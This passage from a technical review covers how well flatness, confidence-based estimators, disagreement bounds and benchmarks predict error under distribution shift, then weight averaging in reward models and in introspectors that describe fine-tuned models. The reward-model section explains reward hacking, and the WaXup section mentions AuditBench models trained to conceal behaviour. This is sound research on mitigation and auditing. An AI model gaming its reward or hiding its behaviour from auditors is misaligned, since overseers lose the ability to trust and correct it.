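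Their results on ranking are more favourable to flatness. They trained small four-layer networks on rotated digits with ERM, SWAD and two other methods, using six random seeds for each, and networks at flatter minima were more accurate on unseen angles. This is compatible with the results on CLIP, since the networks, training methods and shifts were different. Raw sharpness values were not comparable across methods, because different methods produced features of different sizes, so they had to align the scales before plotting the methods together.

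Schapiro and Zhao (2024) derive a bound in *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that adds sharpness to the Wasserstein distance between domains, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They assume that the loss changes at a limited rate when the inputs, labels or weights change. Under that assumption, a fixed network's errors on two domains differ by at most a multiple of the Wasserstein distance, however sharp the network's minimum is. Adding a sharpness term therefore makes this bound larger without providing more information about the shift.

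Schapiro and Zhao acknowledge the gap between theory and practice. They extended their analysis to models that adapt gradually through a series of unlabelled domains, but the resulting bound grows at the same rate as an earlier one that does not use sharpness, and is somewhat looser for finite data. They suggest that an analysis specific to SAM, a training method that seeks flat minima, could give a better bound.

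In their experiments without adaptation, SAM was more accurate on the target than Adam, a standard optimiser, on all four datasets. The average gain was 3.4 points, which they report as a relative improvement of 4.76%. The learning rate was 0.01 for SAM and 0.001 for Adam, so flatness may not account for the whole gain.

The size of the error depended much more on the target than on the optimiser. For two of the datasets, the source was MNIST digits and the network was the same type. SAM's target accuracy was 93.9% when the shift changed the pixel values and 26.1% when it rotated the digits by 60 degrees. Adam's was 85.0% and 25.3%.

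### Other proxies across 172 pairs of datasets

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, tested a wider range of scores. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks with nine architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet or a larger version of it. They built 172 pairs of source and target data from 36 datasets, including PACS, Terra Incognita and DomainNet. They then measured how closely ranking the networks by each score matched ranking them by target error.

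Source error was the best predictor of target error among the scores computed on source data. Accuracy on artificially corrupted images and on adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause mistakes, also correlated with target accuracy. But when Wenzel and colleagues fitted a line that predicted target accuracy from source accuracy, these scores explained little of the remaining differences. Calibration on source data, which measures how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy, did not predict target error.

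Wenzel and colleagues also tested invariance. Each network had only one training dataset, so there were no separate domains to compare. The study therefore split the data into groups chosen to maximise the IRM penalty, and measured how much the network's behaviour differed between them. This score did not predict target error overall, although it did help predict calibration on target data. Greater differences between groups went with higher target accuracy on Terra Incognita but lower target accuracy on FMoW, the satellite images.

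This is evidence against ranking models by one IRM-based score, but it does not test Fishr's gradient variances. Wenzel and colleagues mention an earlier study in which measures related to the Fisher information were the best predictors of generalisation. Gradient variance approximates the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, so a Fishr-like score might rank models better than the IRM-based one did, but even a good ranking would not give the size of the error.

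Source accuracy has the same limitation. Averaged over all the dataset pairs, the nine architectures had source errors between 10.1% and 14.5% and target errors between 36.4% and 44.3%. Both averages ranked the architectures in the same order, apart from ties, but Wenzel and colleagues needed target labels to find out that the target errors were 26 to 30 points higher.

Individual dataset pairs were less regular. Wenzel and colleagues describe four typical patterns:

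| Source and target | Relation between the networks' accuracies |
|---|---|
| DomainNet clip art, sketches | Target accuracy rises with source accuracy |
| PACS sketches, photos | Source accuracies are nearly equal, but target accuracies differ widely |
| DomainNet infographics, quick drawings | Source accuracies differ, but target accuracy is always very low |
| Terra Incognita location 46, location 38 | No clear relation |

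They never found a pair in which higher source accuracy systematically went with lower target accuracy, and they conclude that raising source accuracy is still a good strategy. Higher source accuracy can go with lower target accuracy on Colored MNIST, but its designers built it to have this property.

In Wenzel and colleagues' study, the best predictor for each target dataset was a network's average accuracy on the other shifted datasets from the same task. This average also contained information that source accuracy did not. A deployer with labelled data from several hospitals can do the same by holding some of them out of training, as in DomainBed's cross-validation rule. The new hospital must still affect the model in a similar way to the others.

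### Moving averages and the choice of checkpoint

Arpit and colleagues' study of moving averages provides the strongest evidence that weight averaging can make source accuracy more informative. During ordinary fine-tuning, a network's target accuracy can swing widely while its accuracy on held-out source data stays fairly steady. The checkpoint with the highest source accuracy may therefore come from a low point in target accuracy.

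Arpit and colleagues recorded both accuracies at regular intervals during training and computed Spearman's rank correlation between them. The correlation is 1 when the two accuracies rank the checkpoints in the same order, 0 when the rankings are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. The table gives the results on Terra Incognita, with each camera site as the target in turn. Each ensemble contained six networks from separate runs.

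| Target site | Single network | Moving average | Ensemble of single networks | Ensemble of moving averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L100 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| L38 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| L43 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| L46 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.61 |

For single runs, averaging raised the mean correlation over the four sites from about 0.17 to 0.73. For ensembles, the correlation rose at three of the four sites but fell from 0.59 to 0.38 at L43. Arpit and colleagues found that the correlation also improved in most cases on the other real-image datasets. In a separate experiment on Terra Incognita, they varied training length from 1,000 to 10,000 steps. The selected model's target accuracy was more stable with averaging, which supports the view that averaging makes checkpoint selection more reliable.

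This benefit applies to checkpoints from one run. The appendix to *Ensemble of Averages* compares independently trained networks on PACS and Terra Incognita at the same point in training. The rank correlation between their source and target accuracies was poor with or without averaging. DomainBed's selection rules are used to choose among separate runs with different hyperparameters, so a moving average does not solve that problem.

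Part of the higher correlation within a run may simply reflect progress during training. A moving average changes slowly, and if its source and target accuracies both rise steadily, their rank correlation is 1. The correlation then shows that later checkpoints are better on both domains, which is useful for deciding when to stop but helps little in predicting how accurate the final network will be.

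Rank correlation also ignores the size of the accuracies. Suppose four checkpoints have source accuracies of 80%, 85%, 88% and 90%. Their accuracies are 75%, 80%, 83% and 85% on one target, and 30%, 35%, 38% and 40% on a second. The rank correlation between source and target accuracy is 1 for both targets, and the checkpoint with the highest source accuracy is the best on both. Its error is 15% on the first target and 60% on the second.

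## Estimating error from unlabelled test data

A network's outputs on target inputs differ between target domains, so they can carry information about its error that flatness and invariance penalties lack. Collecting these outputs requires no labels, so a hospital considering a tumour classifier can run it on thousands of its own scans before any doctor has annotated them. Most error prediction methods combine such outputs with the network's accuracy on held-out source data.

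### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Suppose two target domains contain the same images but with different labels. An estimator that uses only the network, the source data and the unlabelled images gives the same estimate for both. In a two-class task, reversing every label turns an accuracy of 90% into 10%, so any single estimate is at least 40 points wrong in one of the domains. More unlabelled images do not help, so a researcher has to assume something that rules out one of the two labellings.

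The usual assumption is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but each input keeps its label. This is enough to estimate error if every kind of target input also occurs in the source data, because the researcher can measure accuracy on each kind and weight the results by how common that kind is in the target data. But if the source images are all photographs and the target images include pencil sketches, the researcher also has to assume something about how a network's outputs on unfamiliar inputs relate to its mistakes.

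Reweighting can greatly overestimate accuracy when the labels do change, as they do in Colored MNIST. A network that fits the pooled training data perfectly, and therefore always follows colour, is right on 94% of the source images in which colour and shape point to the same label and on 65% of those in which they conflict. In the reversed domain, the share of conflicting images rises from 32.5% to 70%. Reweighting the source accuracies by the new shares gives an estimate of $0.3\times0.94+0.7\times0.65$, or about 74%, but the true accuracy is 10%. We can tell from the unlabelled images that conflicts have become more common, but not that the labels have changed.

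### Average thresholded confidence and difference of confidences

A network's confidence on an input is the largest probability it gives to any class. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) finds a confidence threshold on labelled source data and then counts how many target inputs exceed it. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, write the two steps as

$$\frac{1}{n_v}\sum_{i=1}^{n_v}\mathbb{1}\left[c(x_i^v)>t\right]=\mathrm{Acc}_S,\qquad \mathrm{ATC}=\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i=1}^{n_t}\mathbb{1}\left[c(x_i^t)>t\right]$$

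where $c(x)$ is the confidence on input $x$, the $x^v$ are held-out source inputs, the $x^t$ are target inputs, and $\mathbb{1}$ counts the inputs that meet the condition. As an invented example, take ten source images, eight of which the network classifies correctly, and ten target images:

| Images | Confidences |
|---|---|
| Source | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.72, 0.60, 0.55 |
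| Target | 0.98, 0.93, 0.88, 0.76, 0.70, 0.62, 0.58, 0.54, 0.50, 0.45 |

Eight of the ten source images score above a threshold of 0.65, which matches the source accuracy of 80%. Five of the ten target images score above it, so ATC estimates the target accuracy at 50%.

The eight source images above the threshold don't have to be the eight that the network got right. The counts match as long as the number of mistakes above the threshold equals the number of correct answers below it. ATC sets the threshold so that this holds on the source data, and assumes that it also holds on the target.

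Difference of confidences (DoC) assumes instead that accuracy falls by as much as average confidence does:

$$\mathrm{DoC}=\mathrm{Acc}_S-\left(\bar c_S-\bar c_T\right)$$

In the example, average confidence falls from 0.825 to 0.694, so DoC estimates an accuracy of $0.80-0.131$, or about 67%. The two methods' estimates differ by 17 points on the same ten target images. On the reversed digits of Colored MNIST, DoC would fail in the same way as reweighting. If the colour-following network's confidence matched its accuracy on source data, its average confidence on the reversed digits would be 74%, and DoC would estimate its accuracy at 74% too.

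How well confidence tracks accuracy also depends on the network. Deng and colleagues tested single networks on many corrupted versions of ImageNet and measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy that a linear fit on the score explains. For ATC, $R^2$ was 0.98 with a vision transformer and 0.41 with a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network.

ATC also applies the same threshold to every class, although a network may be more reliable on some classes than on others. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the threshold with a model, fitted to held-out source data, that estimates how likely the network is to be right in each region of its output scores. On CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, the accuracy estimates from its two variants were off by 0.6 and 4.2 points, compared with 4.6 for ATC and 7.8 for DoC. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the better variant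 was off by 6.6 points and ATC by 3.9. ALSA still depends on the relation between scores and correctness being the same in the target data as in the source data.

### Estimates that use the spread of predictions

Confidence does not measure which classes a network predicts. Under distribution shift, a network may confidently assign most images to a few classes, which is a sign of error if the true classes are evenly mixed.

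Confidence optimal transport (COT) assumes that each class is as common in the target domain as in the source. It assigns a label to every target image, keeping the source proportions and making the average probability that the network gives the assigned labels as high as possible. The estimated error is one minus that average.

For example, suppose two classes are equally common, and a network gives the first class probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 on four target images. Its confidences are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which average 0.75, so the error estimated from confidence alone is 25%. But COT has to assign the second class to two images. The total cost is lowest when these are the last two, whose costs are 0.7 and 0.4, and the estimated error rises to $(0.1+0.2+0.7+0.4)/4=35\%$. A variant called COTT applies a threshold to the costs, much as ATC does to confidence.

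The nuclear norm also combines confidence with spread. The score is the sum of the singular values of a matrix of the network's predicted probabilities, with one row per image, divided by the highest possible sum. With four images and two classes, the score is 1 if the network is certain and predicts each class twice, 0.71 if it is certain and always predicts the same class, and 0.5 if it always gives each class a probability of one half.

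Deng and colleagues tested single networks on many datasets and found an average $R^2$ of 0.98 for the nuclear norm, 0.97 for COT, 0.89 for ATC and 0.87 for DoC. To convert the nuclear norm into an accuracy, a researcher needs test sets with known labels, such as corrupted copies of labelled source images. Deng and colleagues fitted a line to such copies and found that real test sets, including sketches and newly collected photographs, fell close to it. COT and the nuclear norm became less reliable when some classes were much rarer than others.

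### Neighbourhood invariance

Another approach is to change each target input slightly and check whether the prediction changes. In *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022) generate ten altered versions of each input and record the share that the network puts in the most common class. They average these shares over the target data to get a score that later work calls neighbourhood invariance.

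The method relies on the assumptions that networks with more stable predictions make fewer mistakes and that the alterations produce realistic inputs. Its results depend heavily on the choice of alterations. In Ng and colleagues' tests on small images, the rank correlation between score and target accuracy (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.75 with RandAugment, a set of standard image distortions, but about 0.2 with randomly erased patches or with only flips and crops. The correlation for ATC was 0.54.

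Stable predictions can also be consistently wrong. A network that classifies reversed digits by colour would give the same answer after small rotations and crops, so its score would be high.

Like the nuclear norm, the score has to be converted into an accuracy. Ng and colleagues did this by fitting a line to the accuracies of other networks, trained on different domains, on labelled target data. With RandAugment, their predictions on images were off by 4.0 points on average, compared with 4.4 for ATC, but ATC used no target labels.

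### Accuracy on the line

The accuracies of other networks can be useful even without a special score. Miller and colleagues reported in 2021 that, for many pairs of source and target data, networks with different architectures and training methods fall close to a line when their target accuracy is plotted against their source accuracy. Researchers usually fit the line after transforming both accuracies:

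$$\Phi^{-1}(a_T)=m\,\Phi^{-1}(a_S)+b$$

Here $a_S$ and $a_T$ are the source and target accuracies, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. The slope $m$ and intercept $b$ differ between dataset pairs, so fitting them requires target labels. Once they are fitted, a researcher can predict a new network's target accuracy from its source accuracy.

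Effective robustness is a network's target accuracy minus the accuracy the line predicts. With $m=0.9$ and $b=-0.7$, the line predicts a target accuracy of 67.5% for a network with 90% source accuracy. If that network reaches 75%, its effective robustness is 7.5 points.

The linear relation between source accuracy and accuracy under shift does not always hold. Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022), in *Models Out Of Line*, measured it for CIFAR-10 networks from which they had removed many of the weights. Source accuracy often predicted accuracy on newly collected images and on images with changed brightness, but the relation did not hold for pixelated or noisy images. Among networks made by selecting some of the weights of a randomly initialised network, those with higher source accuracy could even have lower accuracy on noisy images.

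CLIP models are a more practical case of reversal. Buades and Lisani found that fine-tuning them on ImageNet can raise their accuracy there and lower it on shifted data. Wenzel and colleagues' results suggest that reversals are uncommon among ordinary fine-tuned networks, but a deployer cannot rule one out from source accuracy alone.

Baek and colleagues found in 2022 that when networks' accuracy on target data is linearly related to their accuracy on source data, the rate at which pairs of networks agree tends to follow the same line. A researcher with several networks can therefore fit the line without target labels. This method, called agreement on the line, assumes that the two lines coincide, an assumption that can fail when networks make the same mistakes.

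### Error bounds from disagreement

A deployer may prefer a cautious upper bound on the error to a best guess. Rosenfeld and Garg proposed such a bound in 2023, which Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, restate and refine. It starts from the disagreement discrepancy between two classifiers, which is the share of target inputs on which they disagree minus the share of source inputs on which they disagree:

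$$\Delta(h,h')=\epsilon_T(h,h')-\epsilon_S(h,h')$$

If $h'$ always gave the correct label, its disagreement with $h$ would be the error of $h$, and $\Delta$ would be the exact rise in error from source to target. Nobody has this perfect classifier for the target, so the method trains a critic, a second classifier that agrees with the network on source data and disagrees with it as much as possible on target data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the network's target error is then at most

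$$\hat\epsilon_S(h)+\hat\Delta(h,\text{critic})+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2n_Sn_T}}$$

where $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of source and target examples. Suppose a network has a source error of 10%, and its critic disagrees with it on 3% of source inputs and 28% of target inputs. With 10,000 examples from each domain and $\delta=0.01$, the last term is 3.4 points, so the bound on the target error is $10+25+3.4=38.4\%$.

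The bound assumes that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the correct labels. This is often plausible because the critic, unlike the correct labels, is trained to disagree. The bound also assumes that a single labelling is correct in both domains. Without this assumption, it needs an extra term, the sum of the source and target errors of the best single classifier, which can't be computed without target labels.

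Colored MNIST violates the assumption. The largest discrepancy any critic can reach is 37.5 points, the increase in the share of images in which colour and shape conflict. The colour-following network has a source error of 15%, so the bound is 52.5% plus the small sampling term, well below the true error of 90%. The best single classifier uses shape and has an error of 25% in each domain, so the extra term would add 50 points. The bound would then be valid but useless, because it would exceed 100%.

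Mishra and Liu refine the method for target inputs that resemble source inputs. The original method trains the critic both to agree and to disagree with the network on such inputs, which can make the bound too pessimistic. Their overlap-aware version (ODD) trains another classifier to distinguish the two domains, and gives less weight to disagreement on target inputs that this classifier classifies as source inputs. This adds the assumption that the network makes no more mistakes on overlapping target inputs than on overlapping source inputs.

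The bounds were compared with ordinary estimators on ten image datasets and one text dataset. The table gives the average absolute difference, in percentage points, between predicted and true accuracy. Coverage is the share of predictions that did not exceed the true accuracy. Domain-adversarial training penalises a network when its features reveal which domain an input came from.

| Method | Error, other training | Coverage, other training | Error, domain-adversarial | Coverage, domain-adversarial |
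|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoC | 10.5 | 16% | 10.8 | 2% |
| ATC | 6.6 | 29% | 8.3 | 20% |
| COT | 7.0 | 25% | 8.1 | 18% |
| Original bound, critic trained on features | 28.4 | 100% | 18.9 | 100% |
| Original bound, critic trained on class scores | 15.3 | 99% | 8.8 | 75% |
| ODD, critic trained on features | 25.4 | 99% | 16.6 | 93% |
| ODD, critic trained on class scores | 11.9 | 93% | 7.4 | 73% |

ATC and COT estimate accuracy more closely on average than the bounds do, but they usually overestimate it, which is more dangerous for a deployer than underestimating it. The original bound holds in every case when the critic is trained on the network's features, but it is then 28 points too low on average for networks without domain-adversarial training. With class scores, ODD is 3.4 points closer than the original bound for these networks, but coverage falls from 99% to 93%, below the 99% that the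 theorem guarantees when its assumptions hold.

### ODP-Bench

Most early tests of error prediction used corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. To cover more kinds of shift, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten algorithms on 1,444 trained networks and 29 target datasets. For each dataset, they computed Spearman's rank correlation between each algorithm's scores and the networks' true accuracies, and counted an algorithm as effective if the correlation exceeded 0.7.

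The table averages their results by type of shift for six of the algorithms. "Worst subgroups" covers three datasets with strong spurious correlations, where the test set contains only one group, such as waterbirds photographed on land.

| Type of shift | Datasets | ATC | DoC | Neighbourhood invariance | Agreement on the line | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic corruptions | 4 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
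| Image style | 5 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Data collection | 8 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Camera location | 3 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Background (NICO++) | 1 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Worst subgroups | 3 | 0.22 | 0.15 | −0.32 | 0.04 | −0.89 | −0.85 |
| Time and region (FMoW) | 1 | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
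| Laboratory batches (RxRx1) | 1 | 0.98 | −0.74 | −0.54 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Video frames (ImageNet-Vid) | 1 | −0.10 | −0.69 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Photographs chosen to be hard (ImageNet-A) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Demographic groups (CivilComments) | 1 | 0.81 | −0.10 | – | 0.82 | −0.35 | 0.54 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that current algorithms work well on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts. The best algorithms do better than this suggests, with ATC and agreement on the line reaching correlations above 0.7 on 19 and 20 of the 29 datasets, respectively. The average over all ten algorithms is lower partly because one of them, meta-distribution energy, correlated negatively on most datasets.

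The larger problem is that an algorithm's reliability varies unpredictably from one dataset to another. ATC ranked networks almost perfectly on RxRx1, a set of cell images, but its correlation was only 0.30 on Camelyon17, the tumour images from different hospitals. Agreement on the line had a correlation of 0.98 on RxRx1 and −0.64 on Camelyon17. On Terra Incognita, the camera-trap dataset in DomainBed, none of the ten algorithms had a correlation above 0.44. Someone deploying a network has no labels for the new data, so they can't check whether an algorithm is reliable on it.

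The effect of a false assumption is clearest on the worst subgroups, where all images in a test set have the same correct label although the source data contain both classes. A more accurate network gives more images that label, which moves its predictions further from the source proportions, so COT assigns it a higher error. This is why COT's ranking is almost exactly reversed. Confidence-based methods have a different problem, which is that networks can be confident in wrong predictions. In the CelebA photographs, for example, ERM networks confidently classify blond men as not blond because most blond people in the training data are women.

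Estimation does not fail just because a group is small. When Yu and colleagues evaluated the networks separately on each PACS category, the average correlation of five algorithms stayed between 0.64 and 0.79. They attribute the failures on the other datasets to spurious correlations.

Rankings can also depend on which networks researchers include. On ImageNet-V2, the nuclear norm had a rank correlation of 0.26 in Yu and colleagues' ODP-Bench and 0.94 in Deng and colleagues' study. ODP-Bench used 109 networks from one software library, while Deng and colleagues used 180 ImageNet networks from another and also considered 90 vision-language models. ATC had a rank correlation of 0.99 in both studies, so it was less sensitive to the choice of networks.

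### A foundation model as a second opinion

All these estimates use the outputs of the networks under study, which may share the same bias. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, add evidence from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. Their method, fused reference alignment prediction (FRAP), uses CLIP or SigLIP, a similar model for images and text:

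1. Compute the foundation model's class probabilities from the similarity between each target image and a text description of every class.
2. Rescale these probabilities with a single temperature, chosen to bring them as close as possible to those of the network under study. This step uses only unlabelled target images.
3. Average the two sets of probabilities for each image, weighting each model by its confidence.
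4. Multiply the network's probability for each class by the averaged probability and add up the products. The result is high when the network is confident and the foundation model agrees.
5. Set a threshold on this score with labelled source data, as in ATC, and report the share of target images below it as the estimated error.

Suppose the network gives the first of two classes a probability of 0.9 on each of two images. If the foundation model gives that class 0.8 on one image and 0.2 on the other, the scores are 0.78 and 0.56. ATC would treat the two images alike, because the network's confidence is 0.9 for both.

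Li and colleagues tested FRAP on 18 settings built from ten image datasets. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true error in points:

| Method | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Share of inputs on which two networks disagree | 14.9 |
| DoC | 12.7 |
| ATC | 8.5 |
| COT | 7.7 |
| COTT | 6.7 |
| FRAP with SigLIP | 7.3 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.5 |
| FRAP with SigLIP, fixed temperature | 5.7 |
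| FRAP with random predictions instead of a foundation model | 8.1 |
| CLIP's predictions used as the correct labels | 10.3 |

FRAP with CLIP leads COTT by only 0.2 points and was the best method in 6 of the 18 settings. Its estimates were off by 2.1 points on natural variants of CIFAR-10, compared with 7.0 for the best older method, but they were off by 12.4 points on handwritten digits, where DoC was off by 2.0. Replacing CLIP with random predictions made FRAP's estimates only 1.6 points worse on average, so much of their accuracy comes from the original network and the source threshold.

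The method assumes covariate shift, and it helps most when the foundation model makes different mistakes from the network. Li and colleagues acknowledge that its success depends on how well the foundation model performs on the target data, and that nobody yet has a systematic way to choose that model.

Labelling a small random sample of the target data is a strong alternative. For a network with 50% accuracy, which is the hardest case, an estimate from 40 labelled images would be off by 6.3 points on average, about the same as FRAP with CLIP. This estimate requires no assumption about the type of shift.

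### Averaged and invariance-trained models

Yu and colleagues tested error prediction on PACS networks trained with SWAD, which averages checkpoints, and with CORAL, which aligns feature statistics across domains. The rank correlations were similar to those for ERM:

| Training | ATC | DoC | Neighbourhood invariance | Agreement on the line | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
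| SWAD | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| CORAL | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

These correlations compare networks trained in the same way, so they would not reveal whether an estimator overestimated every SWAD network's accuracy by ten points. The test therefore supports using the estimators to rank averaged networks, but does not show whether their estimates are biased.

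Weight averaging may bias these estimates. If two networks give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their confidences are 0.9 and 0.7, but an ensemble of the two has a confidence of only 0.6. An ensemble's average confidence can never exceed the mean of its members' average confidences, and it falls most where they disagree. A weight average should behave similarly if its members' weights are close together. Members often disagree more on target data, so averaging could lower target confidence while raising target accuracy, and DoC would then underestimate the accuracy. ATC's threshold would correct for an equal drop in confidence in both domains, but not for a larger drop on the target. Overconfident members, like the fine-tuned CLIP model in WiSE-FT, could instead cause an overestimate.

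Averaging can also move a network relative to the accuracy line. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied 33 models made by interpolating between pretrained and fine-tuned CLIP weights, and found that ImageNet accuracy predicted the models' accuracy on shifted data much less well than it did for standard networks. In Lin and colleagues' tests, WiSE-FT and the fine-tuned CLIP model had nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, but WiSE-FT was nine points more accurate on the shifted datasets, so any line based on ImageNet accuracy would miss most of the difference.

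The pretrained CLIP model probably accounts for much of this, because it was already unusually accurate on shifted data for a model with its ImageNet accuracy. When Buades and Lisani averaged two fine-tuned CLIP models without the pretrained one, accuracy rose only slightly on both ImageNet and the shifted data, so the averaged model could have moved along the line. DiWA also averages only fine-tuned networks, so the WiSE-FT result is weak evidence that DiWA would leave the line. DiWA's gain of 2.4 points over ERM is also smaller than the typical error of any estimator in Li and colleagues' comparison. Separate estimates for the two networks would show the gain reliably only if the estimation errors largely cancelled.

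Mishra and Liu's results give the clearest warning about invariance training. Domain-adversarial training reduced the coverage of the original bound from 99% to 75% when the critic used class scores. They explain that such training makes source and target features overlap, even when the network has lost information it needs on the target. It is then hard to find a critic that disagrees with the network only on target inputs, so the bound becomes too optimistic. Gradient penalties such as Fishr do not directly force features to overlap, and neither Mishra and Liu nor Yu and colleagues tested them.

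A successful gradient penalty could make an estimate correct without making it more informative. On Colored MNIST, a shape-only network whose confidence matches its accuracy has 75% confidence on every image, so DoC correctly estimates its accuracy on reversed colours at 75%. DoC's estimate for the colour-following network is almost the same, at 74%, but that network's true accuracy is 10%.

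## Averaging and gradient alignment in language models, reward models and robot policies

Most of the evidence on weight averaging and invariance penalties comes from image classifiers, which researchers can test on a fixed set of labelled images. Researchers have since averaged the weights of reward models and robot policies, and have compared gradients between domains while training language models to reason. Shifts are harder to control in these settings. The text that a reward model scores keeps changing as the language model trains, and measuring a robot's success rate takes repeated trials.

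### Averaged reward models

A reward model scores the responses of a language model. Developers build one by adding a layer to a language model so that it outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. They train it on pairs of responses in which a person or another model preferred one, $y^+$, to the other, $y^-$. The loss for each pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

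where the logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. Reinforcement learning then trains a language model, called the policy, to write responses that score highly.

The policy can also raise its score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. Training itself causes the distribution shift, because it moves the policy's responses further from the ones in the preference data. The labels are also noisy: for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, the people comparing responses agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time.

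In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) applied diverse weight averaging (DiWA) to this problem. They fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained language model on the same preference data, then averaged their weights into a single reward model. The reward models can also start from different checkpoints of one instruction-tuning run, which makes them more diverse.

On out-of-distribution responses, a reward model made by averaging the parameters of two others was at least as accurate at picking the preferred response as the average of their accuracies, with the same weighting used for both averages. Averaging checkpoints from one run worked less well.

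Averaging the weights of several reward models should reduce reward hacking but cannot remove it, because the models share some errors. Suppose 16 responses are equally good, and a reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring response will then be overrated by about 1.77 on average. Now suppose that a quarter of the error variance is common to all the reward models, perhaps because they all learned to favour long answers, and that the rest is independent between models. If averaging weights works like averaging scores, ten models reduce the standard deviation to $\sqrt{0.25+0.75/10}\approx0.57$ and the average overrating to 1.01. With unlimited models, the overrating would still be 0.88.

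Ramé and Vieillard's group tested WARM on summarisation. A policy trained with the averaged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, by the paper's "preference oracle" metric. The group also tracked a separate control reward during training, which rose at first, then fell as the policy began to exploit the reward model. Averaging more models, up to ten, raised the control reward and delayed the fall but did not prevent it. As the trade journalist Roger Montti notes, the paper acknowledges that averaging does not remove every spurious correlation or bias in the preference data.

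Averaging weights was also more robust to wrong labels than averaging scores. According to Ramé and colleagues, each run memorises mislabelled pairs in its own way, and averaging the weights keeps mainly what the runs have in common, while averaging the scores retains the memorised labels. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' argument that weight averaging gives extra influence to features that all the runs have learned. If all the runs have learned to prefer long answers, that preference would gain influence too.

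Averaging ten reward models takes ten fine-tuning runs, so the comparison with a single model does not equalise training compute, although a hyperparameter search may require many of these runs anyway. The win rate and the control reward measure trained policies and do not predict when a reward model will become unreliable. Ramé and colleagues warn that reward models can become badly calibrated on shifted text and give more extreme scores, so a model's confidence may not predict this either.

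### Averaged models as training data

Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) use averaging in *WaXup* to help inspect fine-tuned models. They train an introspector, a small set of extra weights that, when added to a fine-tuned model, makes the model describe what it learned during fine-tuning. Each of the introspector's training examples is a whole model, so distribution shift here means that the introspector has to describe models fine-tuned differently from those it trained on.

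Fine-tuning thousands of models takes a lot of compute, and an introspector can quickly memorise a small collection. WaXup averages the weights of two fine-tuned models to create extra examples, and trains the introspector to describe both behaviours. This relies on linear mode connectivity, since an average of incompatible models would show neither behaviour.

In one experiment, the introspector learned from 987 fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, and described 90 others. The fine-tuning used low-rank adapters, whose size depends on a number called the rank. Another language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5, and the table gives means over ten introspectors:

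| Rank of training models | Rank of test models | No averaging | WaXup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.95 | 4.24 |
| 1 | 64 | 3.89 | 4.19 |
| 64 | 64 | 4.60 | 4.84 |
| 64 | 1 | 4.53 | 4.78 |

WaXup adds between 0.24 and 0.30 whether or not the ranks match, so these results show a general improvement more than resistance to shift. However, in a separate test on models with hidden topics of interest, the gain tended to be larger when the ranks differed. The 90 test models had learned tasks whose descriptions appeared in the introspector's training data, so only their weights were unfamiliar to it.

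Boëlle and colleagues also used AuditBench, a collection of models trained to conceal their behaviour. WaXup raised the rate at which introspectors revealed that behaviour by 4.7 percentage points, averaged over six training runs. The baseline was the same introspector without the averaged examples, so the comparison is fairly equal. But an introspector only describes what a model has learned, not how often it will make mistakes.

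### Averaging robot policies

A vision-language-action model controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. It usually combines an image encoder, a language model and a part that produces movements. Developers pretrain it on many tasks and then fine-tune it on demonstrations of a new task, often fewer than 100 recorded in a single room. The fine-tuned policy can fail if the lighting, camera angle or objects change, and it may lose skills it learned in pretraining.

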